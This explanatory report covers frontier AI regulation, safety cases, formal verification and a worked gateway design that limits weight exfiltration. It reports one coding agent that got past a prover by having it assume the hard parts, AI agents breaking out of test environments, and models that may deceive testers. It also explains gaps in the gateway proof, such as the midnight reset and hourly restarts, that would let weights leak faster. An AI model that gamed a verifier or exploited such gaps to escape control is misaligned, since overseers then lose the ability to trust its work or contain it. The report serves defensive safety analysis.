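| Rule | Evidence it asks for | Who judges it | Can they refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
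| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model tests, a safety framework, and a report on why the risk is acceptable | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Not before release, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | The state attorney general and the courts | No, but courts can impose fines |
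| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar documents and incident reports | A new state office and the attorney general | No, but fines are possible |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Auditors the companies hire | No such power announced |
| Bills before Congress | Evaluations, with details that vary by bill | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, if Congress passes them |

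#### The European Union

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code comes closest to requiring a safety case, because the developer must send the AI Office a report for each model explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would make the explanation no longer true.

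The code also addresses two of the weaknesses in the inability argument. Developers must use up-to-date methods to get the best performance out of a model and to reduce the chance that it deceives the testers. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. But developers do not need approval to release a model, so the public may be using it while the AI Office is still reading the report.

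#### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. They must also summarise for the state the risks from using models inside the company. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

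A court can therefore fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own promises, without deciding whether the model is safe enough, so the wording of those promises matters. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most reserved discretion over important steps, such as pausing development, and it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to "consider" a pause.

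The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company could be more careful in practice than its framework. But under SB 53 a court would have to apply the text, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it.

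#### Federal commitments and proposals

In the White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for the companies' internal controls due a month later. The first auditors may therefore start work before they know the standards. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that receives a bad audit can still release its model unless another rule prevents it.

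Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three proposals before Congress in December 2026, all of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have less to judge a safety case against.

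The federal government has already stopped a release without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Export controls let the government block a release, but they do not specify what evidence from a developer would be enough.

### Criticism of AI safety cases

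In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished and base the claim that it is safe on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds into an engine are only one part of the safety argument.

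Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis too narrow. Clymer and colleagues concentrated on catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask what should happen if a model has learned the wrong goal but has so far done only minor harm. In other industries, engineers would record this in a hazard log and track what they did about it. Anthropic's experience supports their criticism, since it raised its risk estimate because of incidents that were far from catastrophic.

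They sketch the kind of case they want instead, which follows the risk from the start of training. A model may learn about biological weapons from its training data, and developers cannot remove every relevant passage. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users sometimes get around the refusals, so developers need further safeguards. At each step the developer records the remaining risk, and at the end a named person accepts it or asks for more work.

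The comparison with engines is limited because AI developers cannot calculate which abilities a change in training data will produce, whereas an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will affect the chance of a fracture. AI developers therefore have to base more of their argument on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that some methods will not transfer, and doubt that formal proof will work for large neural networks. Developers can still record their decisions during training, and Anthropic's August report includes evidence about how it trained the models.

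#### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to safety cases for a different reason. A safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough. If a developer can't honestly show this but wants to release the model anyway, it has an incentive to stretch the argument. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report, in which the developer presents its evidence and estimates the risk, even if the risk is high.

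Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also includes collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They think Greenblatt's complaint applies to badly done safety cases, and that safety engineers have made the same complaint for years. But a good method can still create bad incentives when a company's revenue depends on the conclusion.

Anthropic's reports give some support to each side. The company publicly raised its estimate of misalignment risk, which is what Greenblatt hopes a risk report will allow. In the section on automated research, however, it reported that the acceleration was below the threshold but left out how close the private estimate was.

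#### The Nimrod Review

British safety engineers know this danger from the loss of a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006. It caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel reached a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems should have identified this risk in the safety case it had completed for the fleet less than two years earlier.

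In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for more than 30 years, and saw their task as documenting this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and over 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports properly.

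Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of reassurance. Feakins and colleagues say the ministry considered and rejected the idea. Clymer and colleagues revived the term for a separate document that argues the system is dangerous, which assessors would read alongside the safety case. Barrett and colleagues also want outsiders to look for objections, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

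An outside reviewer helps only if they check the evidence and are free to report what is wrong with it. METR checked Anthropic's survey closely enough to find that one missing answer had been counted as a "no", and it published the mistake. QinetiQ was formally the independent adviser for the Nimrod, but nobody there checked the evidence and reported its faults in this way.

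## Proposals to prove part of a frontier AI system

Some researchers want AI developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before they let it act, rather than rely only on tests and expert judgement. Nobody can do this yet for a general-purpose model, but proofs about the software around a model are already practical, and with recent help from AI systems they take much less work to write.

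### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because an attacker may find a dangerous input that the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they point out, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI systems to come with a numerical safety guarantee, which would need three components:

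- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

One proposed use is screening DNA orders. The world model would describe how a molecule's structure relates to disease, and the specification would set the highest acceptable risk. Before a machine made a sequence, the verifier would have to show that its risk did not exceed that limit. Nobody would need to understand the AI system that designed the sequence, because its designs would have no effect until the verifier approved them. Run-time monitors for neural networks in aircraft rely on a similar idea.

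Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weakest level | A middle level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
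| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 4: a program that keeps adapting its tests to provoke a failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, a test program can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is zero if the proof is complete. Developers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors exactly and its users only roughly. On this scale, Mobileye's rule for following another car would be a level 3 specification.

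### Objections and replies

The world may be too complex to model accurately enough. A system that gives economic advice, for example, would need a model of how millions of people respond to it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include an estimate of its own errors. Suppose it has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step of a plan. If the plan is provably safe in the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least 0.999^*n* for *n* steps. That is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000, which supports their suggestion to approve a system for only a short period at a time. The one in 1,000 figure would have to come from comparing the model's predictions with what happened, so the guarantee would still depend on statistical evidence.

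They also argue that a seriously dangerous AI system must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which means accurate world models must be possible. But such a system might make its predictions from knowledge spread across billions of weights, whereas a verifier needs a model that people have reason to trust. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. ClearSy's book of assumptions did this for the Flushing line. But ClearSy could consult experts who knew how wheels, rails and brakes behave, and nobody understands society's response to a new AI system that well.

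It is also unclear how to specify "harm". Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on who follows it and when, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. A simpler measure might match harm well in ordinary use but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for that measure.

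Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict. They would start with targets that are easier because they don't require a definition of harm, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences, but a proof that it does so correctly covers only the sequences on the list.

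A proof does not cover events that the model leaves out. The ACAS X proof assumed that an intruding aircraft never changed its vertical speed, so it did not apply to one that did. Dalrymple and colleagues want models to allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting one response. But the wider the range, the less a verifier can approve. If the model allows for a chatbot's users doing anything with an answer, hardly any useful answer will be provably harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a backup when observations contradict the model, but as in aircraft, this works only if there is a safe backup.

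### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple led a programme on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Its original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

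In November 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI models for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the plan to the programme's software tools.

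Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by proving properties of software and equipment, beginning with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

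The programme runs until the end of 2027, and much of what Ammann describes is still a goal. The planned tools include a common language for modelling software, physical equipment and uncertainty, and a database that can reject entries that lack a valid proof. ARIA originally aimed to guarantee that frontier AI was safe to use, but it now mostly uses frontier AI to provide guarantees about other systems.

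### What the seL4 proofs cover

The seL4 microkernel shows how much developers can prove about the software around a model. A kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so it could keep an AI agent's program away from everything it does not need. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the developers have proved the following, though not for every type of processor:

- The C code does exactly what its specification requires.
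- The compiled code does what the C code does.
- No program running on the kernel can change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission.
- The system starts its programs with the permissions that the designer specified.

The proof about compiled code is valuable because the compiler is hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably has bugs (Heiser, 2026). In 2026 the developers also completed the proof about secrets for 64-bit Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. But all the security proofs depend on the permissions. If a designer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let them use it.

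Besides the hardware and the start-up code, the seL4 developers list less obvious assumptions, such as the correctness of the code that manages the processor's caches. They also worked out by hand which conditions make the kernel's own use of virtual memory safe, and acknowledge that they could have missed one. They consider all these assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof checker.

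The developers finished the main proof in 2009. In more than 15 years of use since then, with hundreds of tests for every change to the code, nobody has found a case where the proved code violates its specification. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. Version 17.0.0, released in 2026, concentrated on that unproved code, and Anthropic had reported a number of the problems. Ammann adds that seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

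Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The seL4 record is one such figure, although it comes from the project itself. It also counts only departures from the specification, not mistakes in the specification, which are one reason the developers still test the proved code.

### Proofs about very small transformers

Frontier language models are transformers, neural networks that calculate how much weight to give each part of their input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. On average, the transformers are right for 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. These proofs cover every possible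 input, unlike the proofs about image classifiers, which concern small changes to one image.

The simplest proof is to try every input and count the correct answers. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues studied how the networks work. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weight. If the input is 50, 49, 20 and 10, for instance, 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the output is 50. Knowing this, the researchers could leave out most of the inputs and assume the worst about any details they had ignored:

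| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.31% |
| Rely more on the explanation of how the network works | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks get about 13,000 inputs wrong, but the proof in the second row allows for almost 790,000 because the networks also contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way. For example, 10,000 random errors of one point each typically add up to about 100 points, but in the worst case they add up to 10,000.

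Nobody could try every input to a real language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments that receives 1,000 of them at a time has roughly a 1 followed by 4,700 zeros possible inputs. The shorter proofs require understanding nearly everything the network does, and nobody understands a frontier model that well.

The task in these experiments, finding the largest of four numbers, is also perfectly specified, because the correct answer is never in dispute. A proof of 99.9% accuracy would still be a weak safety guarantee, because it does not identify the inputs the model gets wrong, and an attacker would look for them.

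### Cheap proofs and the specification

Proofs about ordinary software used to need years of expert work. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. The team trained a small AI model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06%, on a different selection of theorems.

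General-purpose coding agents can now write proofs about software without special training. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers gave whole theorems to Claude Code and got better results than specialised systems had. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code wrote a correctness proof for part of a compiler while researchers guided and reviewed its work.

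Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that language models suit this task because the proof checker rejects any nonsense they write, and they have to try again. People still have to check what the proof assumes, since one of Philipp's agents got past the prover by setting it to assume the difficult parts.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much larger effort, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on vast numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. It turned these tests into statements about every input of up to 64 megabytes, then proved that no such input causes a crash. According to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации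 существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. Nobody will read proofs that long, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis warned, but a computer can check them.

The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, in a simplified model of one type of processor and of Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show only that the code does not crash, and a program can reveal one customer's records to another without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such faults, which automated tools rarely detect, as violations of implicit rules about how the software should work. Because the rules are implicit, there is no specification to prove the program against. AI can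 prove more when people have written a specification. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format.

Even a sensible specification can require less than it seems to. According to a main theorem that kirancodes quotes about the compression program written in Lean, decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem.

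AI can write both proofs and specifications, but it is less reliable at writing specifications, and no proof checker can determine whether a specification is the right one. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked an AI system to translate into Lean the false statement "if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The AI system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false statement became provable.

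Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they cite studies by others. In one, Lean accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics as properly formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in machine-written specifications. Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so people will need to check these most carefully.

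### A worked example: limiting what a server can send

Suppose a frontier model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB) and are stored on a server with one network connection. To make them harder to steal, the developer wants to prove that no more than 2 GB a day can leave through that connection. At that rate, a thief using only this route would need at least 1,000 days to copy all the weights.

It would be difficult to prove this about the server itself. Its AI chips read and write memory directly, and the seL4 proofs assume that no device misuses that ability. The developer therefore connects the server to the network through a small gateway computer, which runs seL4 and this program:

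```
to send a packet:
    if sent + size of packet > 2 GB:
        refuse it
    otherwise:
        sent = sent + size of packet
        pass the packet to the network card

at midnight:
    sent = 0
```

The proof must show that the program never passes on more than 2 GB between one midnight and the next. It uses the invariant that `sent` equals the amount passed on since midnight and is never more than 2 GB. This holds at midnight, when both amounts are zero. Each packet preserves it, because the program refuses any packet that would take the total over 2 GB. A coding agent could probably write this proof with little help.

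The gateway can still send 4 GB within a few minutes, 2 GB just before midnight and 2 GB just after. If the developer meant the limit to apply to any 24 hours, the specification is wrong. Restarts are a bigger problem if the gateway keeps `sent` only in ordinary memory, because the count then returns to zero each time. A faulty power supply that restarted the gateway every hour would raise the limit to 48 GB a day, enough to send out all the weights in six weeks. The proof does not cover this because it assumes the program runs without interruption. One remedy is to start the count at 2 GB after a restart, so that the gateway sends nothing until the next midnight.

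The proof is only one of the things the developer needs:

| Claim or assumption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The program obeys the daily limit | Formal proof |
| No other program on the gateway can use the network card or change the count | The seL4 proofs, if they cover this processor and its settings, and a check of the permissions |
| The network card sends only what the program gives it and does not overwrite memory | Proof or review of the card's driver, and tests of the card |
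| A restart does not reset the count to zero | Tests with repeated power cuts |
| The clock is right | A second time source and a record of every adjustment |
| The gateway runs the program that the developer proved | A comparison of the installed program with the proved one after every update |
| The server has no other way to send data | Inspection of its cables, wireless equipment and maintenance ports by an outside team |
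| Losing 2 GB a day is acceptable | Expert judgement about how useful part of the weights would be to a thief |

The seL4 proofs help mainly with the second row. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, the proofs do not cover the hardware that can restrict a device's access to memory. The gateway would also have to use a single processor core, because the proofs do not yet cover multiple cores.

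An outside inspection is worthwhile because people wrongly assumed in July 2026 that certain AI agents were isolated. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, also lists break-outs from test environments among the incidents that have damaged trust in AI. The developer could also put an independent meter on the cable, which would test the finished equipment, including the network card. But if the meter also reset at midnight, it would repeat the mistake in the specification.

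Even if every row of the table holds, the proof does not touch these risks:

- **Other copies:** An employee could copy a backup, or a thief could take the disks.
- **Other servers:** If 100 servers each hold the weights behind their own gateway, together they can send 200 GB a day, enough for a full copy in 10 days. In seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the former White House cybersecurity official Anjana Rajan warns that each component may behave as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.
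- **Harmful content:** Two gigabytes is enough for more than 300 million words, so the limit would not stop the model from sending dangerous instructions or stolen passwords.
- **Harmful actions:** A command that damages another computer may be only a few bytes long.

The developer could use the proof to support one claim about theft in the report that the European code of practice requires, but would need other evidence for all of these risks. The limit also has to be high enough for the model's ordinary work. A limit of 2 GB a day allows a million answers of 2,000 bytes each. If demand grew to 20 million answers a day, the developer would have to raise the limit to 40 GB. The same proof would still work, but the time needed to copy the weights would fall from 1,000 days to 50.
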